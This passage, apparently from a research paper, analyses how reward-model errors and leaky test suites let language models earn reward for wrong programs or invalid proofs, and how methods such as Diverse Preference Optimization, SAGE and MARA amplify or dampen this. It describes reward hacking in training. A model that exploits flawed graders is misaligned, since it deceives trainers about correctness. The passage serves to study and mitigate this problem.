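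Such mistakes don't average out over training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes gaps in software tests that reward the same wrong program every time. In its experiment, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 tasks, the share of wrong programs that earned a reward stayed flat. By contrast, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that training suppressed accepted wrong answers shared by few prompts and amplified those shared by many. In both cases, a bonus for rarity would add to the pressure toward the wrong answer whenever it is less common than the right one.

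Diverse Preference Optimization is especially vulnerable to reward model errors because it searches a large pool for unusual responses with high scores. A single odd response that the reward model overrates can become the preferred example. SAGE adds less risk because its weights ignore the reward and are usually modest, but they boost wrong answers that were accepted as correct just as readily as right ones.

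MARA can reduce the damage when a mistake gets a higher reward than a correct answer. Suppose the invalid proof scores 1.1 and the two valid ones score 1.0. At β = 0.01, the best policy under an ordinary reverse KL penalty gives the invalid proof more than 99% of the time. With MARA, the best policy gives the invalid proof only a third of the time if all three proofs score above MARA's threshold.
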